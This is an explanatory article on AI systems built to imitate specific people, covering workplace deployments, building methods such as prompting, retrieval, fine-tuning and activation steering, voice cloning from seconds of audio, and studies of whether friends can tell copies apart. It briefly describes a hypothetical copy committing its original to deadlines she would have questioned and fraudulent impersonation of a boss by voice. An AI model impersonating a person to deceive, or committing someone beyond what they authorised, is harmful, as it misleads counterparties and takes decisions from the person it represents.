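# AI agents built to stand in for a specific person or employee

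## What counts as a stand-in for a specific person

Some AI systems imitate one particular real person. People build them from records of that person's work or private life and let others talk to them when the person is busy, asleep, in another job or dead. The practice is new, and vendors and researchers who write about digital twins, clones, doubles, avatars and duplicates often mean different things by the same word. Monsanto's *What to expect when you’re expecting digital twins* lists three meanings of "digital twin of an employee": a model that forecasts how staff will behave, a replica of someone's workflow that exposes bottlenecks, and an AI persona that holds conversations.

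The AI agent modeled on Jeremy Allaire is a conversational persona. Allaire is chief executive of Circle, which issues a stablecoin, a digital token pegged to an ordinary currency. According to *Sorry, I'm not available. Talk to the AI me* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star, he wanted help with writing, so he trained an agent on his podcast interviews, his public writing and internal communications. He called it the "Jeremy Allaire skill". He thought it drafted so much like him that he opened it to his more than 1,000 employees, who can now test ideas on it before bringing them to him.

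The agent is a copy, meaning an AI system built to imitate one particular real person. Allaire is its original, and the interviews, essays and messages are his traces. A stand-in is a copy that someone uses where the original would otherwise have spoken, decided or been present. The agent was only a copy while it just helped Allaire draft, and it became a stand-in when employees began to consult it where they would otherwise have needed him. The deployer is whoever puts a copy to use. Here that is Allaire himself, but it can also be an employer, a family or a company. The employees who ask the agent questions are counterparties, as is any customer, recruiter or mourner who deals with a copy.

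A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue the text it receives, which is called the prompt. A prompt can include instructions and many pages of a person's writing as well as a question, so a general-purpose model can produce answers in that person's manner. Allaire built his copy on Claude, a language model from Anthropic. An agent is a language model with access to tools such as a mailbox, a calendar or a file store, so that its output can send a message or book a room. In law, an agent is someone with the power to act for another person. Much of the trouble with copies arises because a software agent can send an email without having that power.

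*Mimetic Models* (McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2022) gives an early definition that still holds up well: a mimetic model is an algorithm trained on data from a specific individual and designed to simulate that individual's behaviour in new situations. Its main examples are chess engines that play like one human player. The requirement to handle new situations matters most, because the system must respond to somebody with moves or sentences that the person never produced. The paper also distinguishes the creator, who builds the model, from the operator, who uses it. These are often different parties. For instance, the start-up Delphi sells customers tools to turn their own content into a chatbot with their voice.

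A copy doesn't have to reproduce a whole person to count as a stand-in, and none does. Hurshman, Voinea and colleagues, in *Ethics of ‘digital duplicates’ or AI simulations of real people*, refer to "aspects or signs" of a person's psychology, values and communication style, and they include the living, the recently dead and historical figures. A chess engine that plays like a specific person but can't hold a conversation is still a narrow copy of that person.

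### Imitating a person and acting for one

Software can imitate a specific person, act for them, or do both. Imitating someone means producing words, choices, a voice or a face like theirs. Acting for someone means doing things that other people will treat as that person's own actions, such as sending a reply in their name, accepting a meeting or agreeing to a price.

*Cognitive Digital Twins* (Bonagiri, Sepúlveda-Arias and colleagues, 2026) makes nearly the same distinction, between simulating someone and acting as them, and illustrates it with two invented people. Diego is a patient at a mental-health clinic, which builds a model of him from therapy transcripts, prescriptions, sleep data and phone use. Before his care team changes his treatment, they test the change on the model to predict, for example, whether a blunt message would motivate or shame him and whether involving his family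 would help. Diego never deals with the system, and it does nothing in his name. Maya is a designer who buys a product that learns from her emails, documents, meeting transcripts and past decisions. It drafts her replies, settles scheduling conflicts and eventually attends minor meetings as her proxy. It also commits her to deadlines she would have questioned and softens objections she would have put bluntly.

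Both abilities, present or absent, give four combinations.

| | Acts for a person | Acts for nobody |
|---|---|---|
| **Imitates one particular person** | A copy of an employee that answers her mail in her manner and accepts meetings for her | A griefbot, meaning a copy of a dead person made for the bereaved to talk to; the clinic's model of Diego |
| **Imitates no one in particular** | A personal assistant with access to someone's mailbox, calendar and payment card | A general chatbot |

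The personal assistant is the system readers are most likely to confuse with a copy, because it too may know a great deal about one person. McIlroy-Young and colleagues distinguish personalised systems, which model you in order to respond well to you, from mimetic models, which respond in your place. An assistant that books a noon departure because it knows you hate early flights has used your preference without pretending to be you. The boundary is gradual, however. Bonagiri and colleagues would count an assistant as a stand-in once its actions rest on a model of how the user thinks or communicates, as when it declines an invitation because you would have found the host tiresome, and does so in the words you would have used.

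Designers disagree about whether a workplace copy should act for the person it represents. Andersson and Elmqvist (2026), in *From Role to Person*, propose "twin agents" that relay an absent colleague's knowledge, perspective and way of reasoning but should never impersonate the colleague or act on the colleague's behalf. The manager clones in *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot* (2025), by contrast, reproduce a manager's decision logic, voice and appearance, and serve as proxies for the manager's decision-making in the organisation.

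Andersson and Elmqvist's rule is attractive but can be hard to follow. Suppose a colleague asks a copy of Maya whether she could accept a Friday deadline, gets a yes, and tells the client. The copy hasn't sent or signed anything, but Maya must now meet the deadline or make an awkward call to change it. How far a copy acts for its original therefore depends partly on how other people use its answers, which no designer can fully control. Allaire's copy is a borderline case. Staff consult it before they go to him, so he still makes the decision himself, unless an employee treats the copy's answer as the decision and never asks him.

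### What is not a copy

Researchers and marketers often have language models answer as a type of person, such as a rural voter or a nurse in her fifties. These simulations may be useful for testing a proposal on a population, but *Habermolt* (2026), a paper on delegating public deliberation to AI representatives, notes that they "cannot speak to how any specific individual would respond". They become a problem when someone attributes their answers to a named person. Bonagiri and colleagues describe a proxy model that fills the gaps in one worker's records using "workers like Maya". They would hold it to the same standards as an individual model as soon as anyone treats its output as evidence about Maya herself. That seems right, because an employer who acts on the average designer's likely reaction, believing it is Maya's, has been misled.

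An agent built to fill a job role is also not a stand-in for a specific person. *CollectivIQ launches AI workers for workplace roles* (Mitchell, August 2026) describes Digital Direct Reports, a product that assigns software agents to functions such as project management, recruitment and executive support. These agents have names and work in the same business software as their human colleagues, but they are not modelled on anyone. The difference shows when a project manager leaves, because the project-management agent continues unchanged under the next manager, while a copy of the departing manager continues as a copy of a former employee.

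A stand-in for a specific person is also judged by a different standard than a role agent. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for professional work, distinguishes professional competence, which concerns the quality of the work, from personal fidelity, which concerns whose judgment the system represents. Two analysts can read the same records and reach different conclusions because they start from different assumptions or accept different trade-offs. A role agent should reach a good conclusion, while a copy of the more pessimistic analyst should reach the pessimistic conclusion she would. Correcting her pessimism might improve the analysis, but it would make the copy less faithful.

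A recorded message does not meet the definition because it cannot respond. The Star reports that the chief marketing officer of Wasabi, a cloud-storage company, used a video of his AI avatar to "present" at a board meeting he could not attend. The video could not have answered a director's questions. Most deepfakes are also recordings, with words and gestures that their makers choose in advance. McIlroy-Young and colleagues treat this as the main difference between deepfakes and mimetic models, though they grant that an interactive deepfake would be a mimetic model.

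Whether a copy of a person is fraudulent depends on how it is used. Tech Policy Press' *Deepfakes and Beyond* observes that the same duplicate can serve extortion and impersonation or an educational exhibit. A swindler who phones a bookkeeper with an interactive imitation of her boss is using a copy to deceive her about who is speaking. An openly labelled copy of the same boss could run on identical software. A definition of copies should therefore include the fraudulent ones, without treating every copy as a potential fraud.

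### Hard cases

Software that drafts email in your style and leaves each draft for you to approve is a copy, because it has learned from your sent messages and imitates you. It is not a stand-in, because you still read, amend and send each message, which is yours just as it would be if a secretary had drafted it. If you switch off the approval step, the same software becomes a stand-in that acts for you, even though the model hasn't changed. The distinction is less clear if you are tired and approve forty drafts in five minutes without reading them, since the copy is then in substance speaking for you despite your formal approval. McIlroy-Young and colleagues also consider a model whose owner has quietly set it to be more polite than the owner is. It is still a copy, though it deliberately differs from the original, and they ask whether that deceives correspondents any more than following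 advice on how to write politely would.

A human ghostwriter imitates a particular person, sometimes brilliantly, and publishes under that person's name, but is not a copy, because a copy is by definition an AI system. The definition is limited to AI because a ghostwriter can refuse to write a passage, call the client to ask what they really think, and be held liable for breach of contract, and can hold only so many conversations at once. Ghostwriting is still a useful comparison because it shows that people have long accepted imitation in another person's name when that person approves the result. Similarly, someone with a power of attorney can act for another person without sounding like them. Software can now both imitate a person and act for them, cheaply and with as many people as write in.

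A model of a specific person is a copy even if that person never knew of it. McIlroy-Young and colleagues imagine a job applicant who rehearses an interview dozens of times against a model of the interviewer until the answers get a good response. Diego's clinic might likewise run its simulations without telling him. The interviewer's model is not a stand-in, since she would never have sat through the rehearsals herself, but it is a copy because it imitates her and nobody else. The definition of a copy does not and should not require consent. If it did, people copied without their agreement, who have the strongest complaint, would have no word for what had happened to them.

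### How far the practice had spread by 2026

The Texas software company IgniteTech demonstrated MyPersonas at the CES trade fair in Las Vegas in January 2026. The software builds a video-and-voice replica of an employee from recordings and written materials. Farrant reports in *AI software that can create digital clones of employees* that, according to the company, the replicas respond in 160 languages and could spare human-resources managers from answering repetitive questions.

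Bloor Research, a technology consultancy, makes digital copies of its own staff. Its chief analyst, Richard Skellett, built "Digital Richard" from his meetings, research and presentations, and the firm used it as the template for a company-wide programme. MPA's *Digital twins are coming. Is HR ready?*, a trade-press article, reports that one Bloor analyst has since used a copy to manage a phased retirement, that another's copy covered a maternity leave without a temporary hire, and that every new employee is now offered one. The firm's brochure, *Digital Me* (2026), says a copy contains a person's knowledge, their "intellectual voice" and the rules of thumb behind their decisions. It promises that the copy is "disclosed, not disguised" and that it gives one person 500 times the output. Skellett told MPA that his copy was 100 times faster than he was, "like 500 Richards". Neither figure comes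 with a measurement, and the 500 does not follow from the 100, so both are best read as advertising.

Microsoft's *Meet DigitalMe* (June 2026) describes an agent that employees set up to reply for them in Teams and Outlook, the company's chat and email programs, with a label at the top of each message. Microsoft reports that DigitalMe handled 158 questions in one hour-long session, and that it answered around 90% of questions satisfactorily. The company calls it a digital twin, but says that it works from the documents its user can open and that the team is still exploring how it could reflect an individual's working style. DigitalMe acts for an employee but so far barely imitates one, so despite its name it belongs with the personal assistants.

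By October the idea had spread to job applicants. *Your next job candidate might send an AI twin* (Stoller, 2026) reported on the prospect of applicants sending copies of themselves to the first interview. According to The Straits Times' *Sorry, I'm not available. Talk to my AI double* (2026), Greg Buzek, the founder of an advisory firm for retail and hospitality, had been selling conversations with a copy of himself for $30 a month since January. The same article reported that a start-up called Sensay planned to make copies of departing employees that would stay on as consultants of a sort. Demand was less consistent than supply. Lou Shipley, who teaches more than 500 students a year at Harvard Business School, offered them his copy for office hours, but they preferred to talk to him.

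### Five questions

Fidelity is how closely a copy matches its original, and in what respects. It determines whether Shipley's students were missing anything besides his company. A copy may sound right but give the wrong answers, or it may fail only when a case comes up that its traces do not cover. Drift is the growing difference between copy and original, over a long conversation or over years in which the original has changed his mind and nobody has updated the copy. Consent covers who must agree before anyone makes a copy, and who can agree for an original who is dead. Authority covers what the copy may decide or promise in the original's name, and who is responsible when Maya's copy misses the deadline it accepted. Disclosure covers what the counterparty must be told, which may be more than that a machine is answering. An employee at Circle already knows that much, but might still want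 to know whether Allaire has ever said anything like what the copy says.

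## How a copy is built from a person's records

A copy starts as a general-purpose language model, which contains little information about the person being copied unless that person is famous. The builder has to add the person's records, and the method largely determines whether the copy picks up the person's manner, opinions or both. Builders can paste records into the prompt, look up relevant pieces during the conversation, adjust the model's weights (the billions of numbers set in training) or shift the model's internal activity while it generates text. Many copies combine these methods.

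### Putting the person in the prompt

The simplest method is to put what you know about someone in the prompt and tell the model to answer as that person. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) did this for 1,052 American adults in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. An AI interviewer talked with each of them for about two hours, asking for their life story and following up on their answers. The transcripts averaged 6,491 words. Participants also filled in surveys. To put a new question to someone's copy, the researchers gave a general model the interview, the survey answers or both, and told it to imitate that participant. Copies built from demographic facts alone or from a paragraph the participant had written predicted participants' attitudes less well.

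A prompt written from an interview captures what people say about themselves, often with their reasons. Anyone can read it, and correcting it is as easy as editing a document. It misses whatever the interviewer didn't ask about and whatever people don't know about themselves. If a manager wrongly believes she is patient, she will describe herself that way, and her copy will be more patient than she is.

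Prompting has also been poor at reproducing how a person writes. *IMPersona* (Shi, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025) gave three commercial models a hand-picked stretch of 15 to 38 messages from a real chat, along with memories drawn from the person's message history. The models' replies were too polished and far too enthusiastic, although Claude picked up some abbreviations and emoji. These models date from 2024, and current ones may well do better.

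### Looking up old messages

A decade of messages is too long for most prompts, so builders often keep the person's records in a searchable store and fetch only what seems relevant to each turn of the conversation. This is called retrieval-augmented generation.

Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, built such a system to imitate their lead author, who had 434,085 messages from six platforms. Their software split the conversations into chunks of 500 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and converted each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for passages with similar meanings. Whenever someone wrote to the copy, the software compared the current chat with the stored chunks and added the 50 most similar ones to the prompt. The full prompt had about 31,000 tokens, including 25,000 from old messages. The rest included instructions, a 2,400-word autobiography,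 the results of a personality test and notes on the author's writing habits. The model processed the whole prompt again for every reply, at a cost of 3.9 cents per reply.

Retrieval is good at finding specifics, such as what someone said about a film or a former boss, but a passage on the same subject as the question is not always the one that matters. If you ask a copy whether it would take a job in Berlin, the search may return a 2015 chat about a holiday there and miss last month's message saying "I'm never moving again", which doesn't mention the city. Shi and colleagues found that ordinary retrieval often returned disjointed or outdated memories. They had a language model summarise conversations into memories, group related memories, and then group those under broad themes, so that a search could start from a theme and work down to the details. In their tests on acquaintances, however,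 this system did only slightly better than plain retrieval or no memory, and the differences were within the margin of error.

Message archives also contain other people's words. The lead author sent only 38.9% of the messages in his archive, so most of what the model read came from his friends, relatives and colleagues. Their messages help explain his replies, but the model has to keep track of who holds which opinion.

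### Training the model on the person's writing

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller set of examples. Shi and colleagues made these examples from each person's message history. Each one gave the model a conversation up to a certain point, and the target was the reply the person had actually sent. Training adjusts the model's weights to make that reply more probable. After enough examples, the model tends to write replies with the person's usual length, spelling and jokes, without being given a description of their style.

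They used LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of extra ones, so the model keeps its general ability to hold a conversation. Guo, Zhu and colleagues also chose LoRA in *Individual Turing Test* (2026), because adjusting all the weights had badly damaged their model. Trained on only 500 examples, a small open model with a memory passed for the real person about as often as the best prompted model did. Shi and colleagues put the computing cost at under $5.

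Fine-tuned models pick up habits without the reasons for them. Shi and colleagues' models sometimes changed the subject abruptly, probably because real messages respond to things outside the chat, such as a late train or a phone call, which the training data doesn't include.

A copy can also sound like the person without expressing an opinion. Guo and colleagues built several copies of a volunteer from about ten years of private messages and asked them whether big or smaller cities appealed more. The volunteer had chosen big cities because of the people you meet there. The copy that relied on fine-tuning alone called the choice tough, said both had their appeal and asked the question back. A copy that relied on retrieval weighed opportunity against competition at some length and also returned the question. The copy that combined fine-tuning with a memory replied that small cities were too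 slow for it, and human judges ranked its answer highest among the copies'. Across 60 such prompts, fine-tuning helped most with everyday chat, and stored messages helped most with opinions. This pattern is plausible, but the evidence comes from one volunteer and one small model.

As the researchers gave this copy older messages, its replies came closer in wording to the volunteer's real ones, up to about eight years' worth of messages. Adding even older messages made the match slightly worse, perhaps because the volunteer had changed since writing them.

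A vendor that says a copy is "trained on you" may have fine-tuned a model on your records or just put them in a long prompt. It could even have fine-tuned the model on other people's records. Park and colleagues fine-tuned an open model on other participants' data to teach it how people's interviews relate to their survey answers. The model still received information about the participant it was imitating only through the prompt.

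### Steering the model's activations

When a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer takes as input. Steering adds another list of numbers, a steering vector, to the activations while the model is writing, without changing the prompt or the weights.

Tran, Bao and Carpuat (2026), in *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?*, obtain the vector by subtraction. They take a passage in the author's style, y⁺, and have the model paraphrase it with the same content but an opposite style, y⁻. They run both through the model, average the activations h over each passage and take the difference:

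s = h(y⁺) − h(y⁻)

Because the two passages have the same content, most of it cancels, and what remains is roughly the style. When the model writes something new, the software replaces the activations at certain layers with

h′ = h + αs

where α sets the strength. If α is too small, the text still reads like the model's own. If it is too large, the model starts to repeat itself or never stops. The right value differs from text to text, so Tran and colleagues' software raises α until the output breaks down and then backs off.

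One vector per author is too crude, because a writer may favour both short sentences and elaborate metaphors, and a paraphrase that reverses one may not reverse the other. Tran and colleagues therefore made separate vectors for aspects such as tone, perspective, structure and figurative language. The vectors had much in common, but the parts that conflicted also carried information about the author's style. A plain average would partly cancel those parts, so the researchers gave more weight to large components and to vectors that agreed with the others. *From Profiles to Steering Vectors* (2026) divides style differently, with a general vector for a person's stable habits and others for particular contexts, such as writing to a bank or to a sister.

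According to *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026), steering can reproduce differences in style that are hard to put into words, without retraining the model. It also avoids a problem with prompting. When Tran and colleagues simply told a model to imitate a sample, the model scored highly for style largely by reusing the sample's wording.

But steering captures how a person writes and little else. Tran and colleagues used it to rewrite existing text, and a vector designed to cancel out content is unlikely to supply the author's opinions. Steering also requires access to the model's internals, which companies that sell a model only as an online service do not normally give.

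### One system from start to finish

COLLEAGUE.SKILL, an open-source program from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, was designed for teams that lose a colleague along with the knowledge that person never wrote down. It produces a skill, a folder of instructions that an AI agent can load when a task needs it. This is a form of prompting in which a language model first turns the person's records into rules, and the rules go into the prompt instead of the records.

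Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *COLLEAGUE.SKILL*, define the resulting package as

S = (A, M, L)

A is the set of generated files. M is metadata for other software, such as which agents can load the package and how. L is the package's history: its version number, the time of the last update, the number of corrections and the earlier versions a user can return to.

Suppose that Jonas, an engineer on a payments team, is leaving, and his team lead wants to keep his code reviews. An early version of the program's instructions, skills.sh's *create-colleague*, has the agent ask her for an alias for Jonas, a sentence about his job and a sentence about his character. She then supplies his records. The program can collect Jonas's group-chat messages and documents from Feishu, a Chinese workplace platform, and it also accepts emails, PDFs and screenshots. In *colleague.skill*, the project's developer,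 titanwings, recommends collecting long pieces of writing first, then replies in which the person made a decision, and casual messages last.

The model analyses this material along two tracks. The work track covers standards, procedures and rules of thumb. The model might find in Jonas's old review comments that he first checks who is allowed to call a piece of code, then whether the code validates its input, then whether it limits repeated requests, and that he never comments on variable names. The persona track covers how he behaves towards others, such as asking what a change is for before he reads it, writing in fragments and not softening criticism. Once the team lead approves a short summary of each track, the program writes the two tracks to separate files and combines them in a third.

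A new hire asks the copy to review the code for a password-reset page. Under the program's rules, the persona track first sets the copy's attitude to the task, then the work track does the review, and the copy answers in Jonas's style. It might ask what the page is for and then object that nothing stops a stranger from trying ten thousand reset codes. The new hire can also load the work track alone, which should produce the same objection without the brusqueness.

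Zhou and colleagues separate the tracks because systems that imitate people often mix up knowledge, judgment and tone. They treat the work track as primary and the persona as a limited supplement. The early instructions fit poorly with this, because they give the persona's core rules priority over everything else. If one rule were that Jonas never admits a mistake, it could override a sound technical answer. In the developer's demonstration, a user asks the copy of a "blame-shifter" whether he introduced a bug, and the copy responds by asking whether the timeline matches.

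The copy will get Jonas wrong sometimes. Say it tells an intern to follow the standard and not ask why, and a former teammate objects that he would never have said that to an intern. Since the complaint is about behaviour, the program stores a record of the form {scene, wrong, correct}:

- **scene:** reviewing an intern's first change
- **wrong:** states the rule and refuses to explain it
- **correct:** states the rule and describes the outage that led to it

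If the copy had omitted one of Jonas's technical checks, the program would have rewritten the relevant section of the work file or added a new one. In both cases, the program first archives the current version, then raises the version number and regenerates the files that depend on the change.

If a second teammate remembers Jonas being just as curt with interns, the team lead can roll the package back to the earlier version. That restores the old text but doesn't establish which teammate is right, though someone could ask Jonas. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that corrections can build an editor's bias into the package and make disputed evidence look settled.

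Some of the package may not come from traces. In the early instructions, everything except the alias is optional, and the program will generate a colleague from the team lead's description alone. It also translates labels such as "perfectionist" into rules of behaviour that would fit any perfectionist and aren't specific to Jonas. To see how much of the copy comes from his records, a user has to check the list of sources in the metadata. Deleting the copy may not delete those records, because the early version's delete command removes the package's folder, while its collector saves Jonas's messages in another one.

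Zhou and colleagues limit their claims to the files in a package, which users can read, correct, restore, share and delete. They do not claim that the package is a faithful model of the person or that using it improves anyone's work. They leave the question of whether a copy of Jonas would catch the same problems as Jonas to future studies. The project's public page makes a stronger claim, that the skill "actually works like them". titanwings has since renamed the project Distilly, and it now also offers copies of former partners, parents and celebrities.

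### Starting from a public name

A team that wants the advice of a well-known researcher must work from what the researcher has published or said in public, because it has no private messages. *MIMEO* (Kassis, 2026) describes a program that needs only the person's name. The program searches for the person's essays, talks, interviews, podcasts, books and papers, extracts ideas and quotations, groups the ideas that recur and writes a skill file. An average build took about seven minutes and 38 calls to a language model.

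Language models can invent quotations, so mimeo compares each extracted quotation with the saved text of its source and drops those that don't match. Over eight builds it dropped 41 of 311. When Kassis switched the check off, two of the 36 quotations in the finished files were invented, both attributed to living people. With the check on, none of 34 was invented, but one was still attributed to the wrong source. Kassis calls a matching quotation "attested" rather than "verified" because a match shows only that the words appear in the source. An interviewer may have spoken them, or the person may have been describing a view he rejects.

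The sourced file was clearly useful as a reference. Kassis tested four experts' files on 20 questions about obscure passages in their work, and an agent with the right file answered all 20. Without access to the sources, no version of the agent answered more than ten. This gap is partly by design, since Kassis wrote the questions from the same material as the files. A plain keyword search over the saved pages found 15 to 17 of the answers, so it is unclear whether distilling someone's work into a file is better than searching it when needed. The file also helps only if the agent opens it, which it did in just five of 16 runs when left to decide for itself.

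The agent was at least as recognisable as the expert when it used a profile that a model wrote from memory as when it used the file built from sources. But the profile written from memory led it to misstate the expert's documented position on three or four of the 20 questions, while the file built from sources led to no such errors. For a famous person, then, a convincing manner is easy to produce without the person's records, and it is poor evidence that the content is right.

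Mimeo has stricter standards of evidence than COLLEAGUE.SKILL but offers weaker means of correction. Jonas's teammates can object when his copy misrepresents him, but the people in mimeo's public gallery cannot review, correct or remove their files through the system, which Kassis calls an unresolved defect. A public record tends to preserve opinions that its author has since dropped, and it omits what the author learned from practice but never wrote down.

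### Cloning a voice

To speak in the original person's voice, a copy also needs a voice clone, which is synthetic speech made to sound like that person. A program called a speaker encoder first reduces a short recording to a fixed-length list of numbers that describes the voice. The list has 192 numbers in *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report* (Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues, 2026). The encoder in *Confucius4-TTS* (2026) accepts a recording of any length and needs no transcript.

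A speech model then takes these numbers and a new text and predicts a sequence of audio codes. ZONOS3-Mini predicts ten codes for every fifteenth of a second of audio. A decoder turns the codes into sound. The speaker doesn't need to have said any of the words in the new text.

Current systems can clone a voice from very little audio. *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2026) reports doing so from three seconds. OpenAI requires at least five seconds of actual speech for its live voice model and recommends a recording of 10 to 60 seconds, and xAI accepts clips of up to two minutes. A short clip is enough because the speech model has already learned from other people's speech how voices vary, so the clip only has to show which voice to produce. Qwen's model was trained on more than five million hours of speech.

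ElevenLabs' *Voice cloning* describes two products, which differ much as prompting differs from fine-tuning. The instant clone uses the recording as a reference while generating speech, without changing the model's weights. Less than two minutes of audio is enough, but a voice cloned from calm narration may sound different when expressing strong emotion. The professional clone adjusts the weights. It needs about 30 minutes of good audio and, according to the company, handles different kinds of speech better.

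A list of 192 numbers leaves out some details of a voice, so some systems can also work directly from the recording. This preserves more of the speaker's rhythm and intonation but also captures the effects of the room and microphone. Clark and colleagues measured how closely their clones matched the speaker with software that rates the similarity of two voices on a scale up to 100. Clones made from the list of numbers averaged 81.2, clones made directly from recordings averaged 69.8, and genuine recordings of the same speakers averaged 73.8. A clone can apparently outscore genuine recordings because it varies less than a real voice does from one recording to the next. The score is a useful measure of resemblance to a sample, but a clone that scores higher than genuine recordings isn't a closer likeness of the person than those recordings are.

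The voice is separate from whatever writes the words. A developer using xAI's service selects a cloned voice by its identifier, just as they would a built-in one. OpenAI also has developers set the voice separately from the model's instructions, and in one of its examples the instructions are only to read the user's text aloud. The separation is not perfect, since a developer who wants a British accent from OpenAI's live model has to ask for it in the written instructions too. But Jonas's cloned voice could read out his copy's code review, a general chatbot's answer or a swindler's script, and his copy could speak in a stranger's voice. A colleague who recognises Jonas's voice on the phone therefore cannot tell from it whether the words come from Jonas, a careful copy of him or someone who has only a few seconds of his recorded speech.

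## Whether people who know someone can tell the copy apart

Resemblance is how much a copy sounds, writes or looks like its original. Researchers usually test it with a version of the game that the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in which a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and has to say which is which. A copy has to pass for one particular person, not just for a human as in Turing's game, so the result depends on how well the judge knows that person. A stranger can check whether a reply sounds human and fits the few facts they know about the person. An acquaintance can also check whether it sounds like the person, and a close friend may remember what the person said on the subject last week.

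### How much the judge matters

Guo and colleagues mixed a volunteer's own answers to 60 questions with answers from five copies of the volunteer. Seven people who had been friends with the volunteer for at least three years ranked the six answers to each question by how likely the volunteer was to have written them. Five strangers did the same with only a basic profile to go on. The friends ranked the volunteer's own answers first more often than any copy's, and the lead over the best copy was statistically significant (p = 0.006). The strangers preferred one of the copies to the volunteer. That copy drew on stored messages but had no fine-tuning, and the friends found copies of that kind the least convincing. Strangers probably rely on a general idea of how people write, which a language model's fluent answer may fit better than a real person's terse one.

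*Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023) reports an experiment with GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, fine-tuned on the writings of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. The researchers asked Dennett ten questions, had the model answer each one four times, and asked 425 people to pick out Dennett's answer from the five. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. Twenty-five experts on Dennett's work were right 51% of the time, though the researchers had expected 80%. Readers of philosophy blogs were right 48% of the time, and ordinary participants did little better than guessing.

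In the IMPersona experiment by Shi and colleagues, people who were closer to someone were not clearly better at telling that person from a copy. The experiment used copies of 12 people. Each of 114 judges had three-minute text chats with someone they knew or with a copy of that person, then said which it had been. Judges were more accurate if they often texted the original or had more experience of AI. Even friends and siblings struggled if they seldom texted the person, which may be because they didn't know how the person types.

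### Which copies pass

The best copy in IMPersona, a small fine-tuned model with a memory, passed for the real person in 44% of its chats. Claude, the best of the prompted commercial models, passed in 25%, and GPT-4o passed in 5%. Judges knew they might be talking to an AI, and the real people passed in only 71% of their chats, so the copy's 44% is best compared with that figure.

Fine-tuned copies did better with acquaintances in both Shi and colleagues' IMPersona and Guo and colleagues' Individual Turing Test, so the two studies disagree less than they seem to about whether fine-tuning or retrieval makes the better copy. Guo and colleagues' comparison is cleaner because all their copies used the same small model. Their judges ranked fine-tuning alone above retrieval alone 61% of the time, and the two combined above retrieval alone 69% of the time. Shi and colleagues compared a small fine-tuned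 model with larger prompted ones, so their result may reflect the choice of model as well as the method.

Stored messages helped Guo and colleagues' copies most with opinions, and their effect was also uneven in IMPersona. When Shi and colleagues added a memory to their fine-tuned model, judges' average rating of how human it seemed rose from 3.5 to 4.2 out of 7 on personal topics, such as a favourite holiday, but fell from 3.5 to 3.2 on impersonal topics, such as whether a hot dog is a sandwich. Both changes are small given the number of chats, but the fall may have happened because the model sometimes forced remembered details into conversations where they didn't belong.

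*TwinVoice* (Du, Guo and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, that scores six abilities separately. Three concern what a person says (consistent opinions, memory and reasoning) and three concern how they say it (vocabulary, tone and sentence structure). The material comes from Chinese microblogs, chats on the messaging service Telegram, and novels. When models only had to pick a person's real reply from four options, the best model was right 76% of the time. Writing a reply was harder. When a language model judged each reply against three wrong ones, the best model's replies won only 49% of the time. Across the tests, models did best on vocabulary and opinions and worst on tone and memory.

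Developers can use these scores to decide what to improve, but the scores don't show whether a friend would be fooled, because none of the judges knew the people. The three annotators in the human comparison didn't know them either. They averaged 64% on a sample of 50 microblog questions, and GPT-5 scored 60%, a difference of two questions.

### A copy against the person's friends

None of these experiments shows how well a human impersonator would do in place of the copy. Wellyanto and colleagues tested this with their Personal Imitation Game. An interrogator chats by text with two players, labelled only X and Y. One is the target, who writes as himself, and the other is an impersonator who tries to pass for him. All three know one another. They have up to ten minutes to discuss a problem such as how to get a baby elephant down from the roof of a skyscraper, and then the interrogator says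 which player is the target. The topics are deliberately impersonal, and anyone who tries to identify the target with a personal question, such as one about last year's birthday present, forfeits the prize money.

The researchers first ran the game without any AI, on ten groups of three friends who took turns in each role. Interrogators found the target in 17 of 30 rounds, which is not significantly better than chance (p = 0.58). Their confidence averaged 72% when they were wrong and 86% when they were right. The closest group of friends got every round wrong, while the next two closest got every round right. A close friend may be both a better judge and a better mimic, but with only three rounds per group, guessing alone would leave about two or three groups in ten all right or all wrong.

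The researchers then tested a copy of their lead author, made by prompting Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, with passages from ten years of his messages. They recruited 20 of his friends, in pairs, who had known him for two to 13 years and believed that all the players were human. In the first round, the copy took the author's place, one friend impersonated him and the other judged. Seven of the 10 judges chose the copy over the friend as the real person. In the last round, each friend chatted separately with the author and the copy, and 13 of the 20 chose the author.

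Both results could easily be luck. If the judges were only guessing, they would split 7–3 or more unevenly about a third of the time (p = 0.34), and 13–7 or more unevenly about a quarter of the time (p = 0.26). So the experiment doesn't establish that the copy is more convincing than a friend or less convincing than the author.

The result also doesn't show that the copy is indistinguishable from the author. The friends were right in 13 of 20 rounds, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 43% to 82%, so they might be guessing or might be able to pick out the author four times in five. Even if their true rate were 65%, a test of 20 rounds would give a statistically significant result only about one time in four. To show that nobody can tell the two apart, the researchers would need far more rounds, with a success rate that stayed close to half.

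Wellyanto and colleagues distinguish between beating a friend, beating the author and being indistinguishable from him. A copy can beat a friend because the friend is a poor mimic. Another comparison with human mimics is less favorable to the copy and shows no advantage over a friend. In the games without AI, impersonators beat the real person in 13 of 30 rounds (43%), while the copy beat the author in 7 of 20 (35%). The players were different, however, and the gap is well within chance.

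The set-up makes the last round even harder to interpret. By then all the judges had read the copy's messages in the first round, and half had spent that round impersonating the author. The author also had to keep up two chats at once, which may have made him seem less like himself, while a separate instance of the copy handled each chat. The researchers did not test a version without the ten-year message archive, so it is unclear how much the archive contributed. They accept that a prompt alone might account for much of the result.

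### What gives a copy away

After the games without AI, Wellyanto and colleagues asked the players how they had recognised one another, and sorted the clues into 12 kinds. Most groups relied on the same four: choice of words, typing habits such as typos and emoji, signs of diligence, and signs of sociability. Players rarely mentioned a person's values or preferences.

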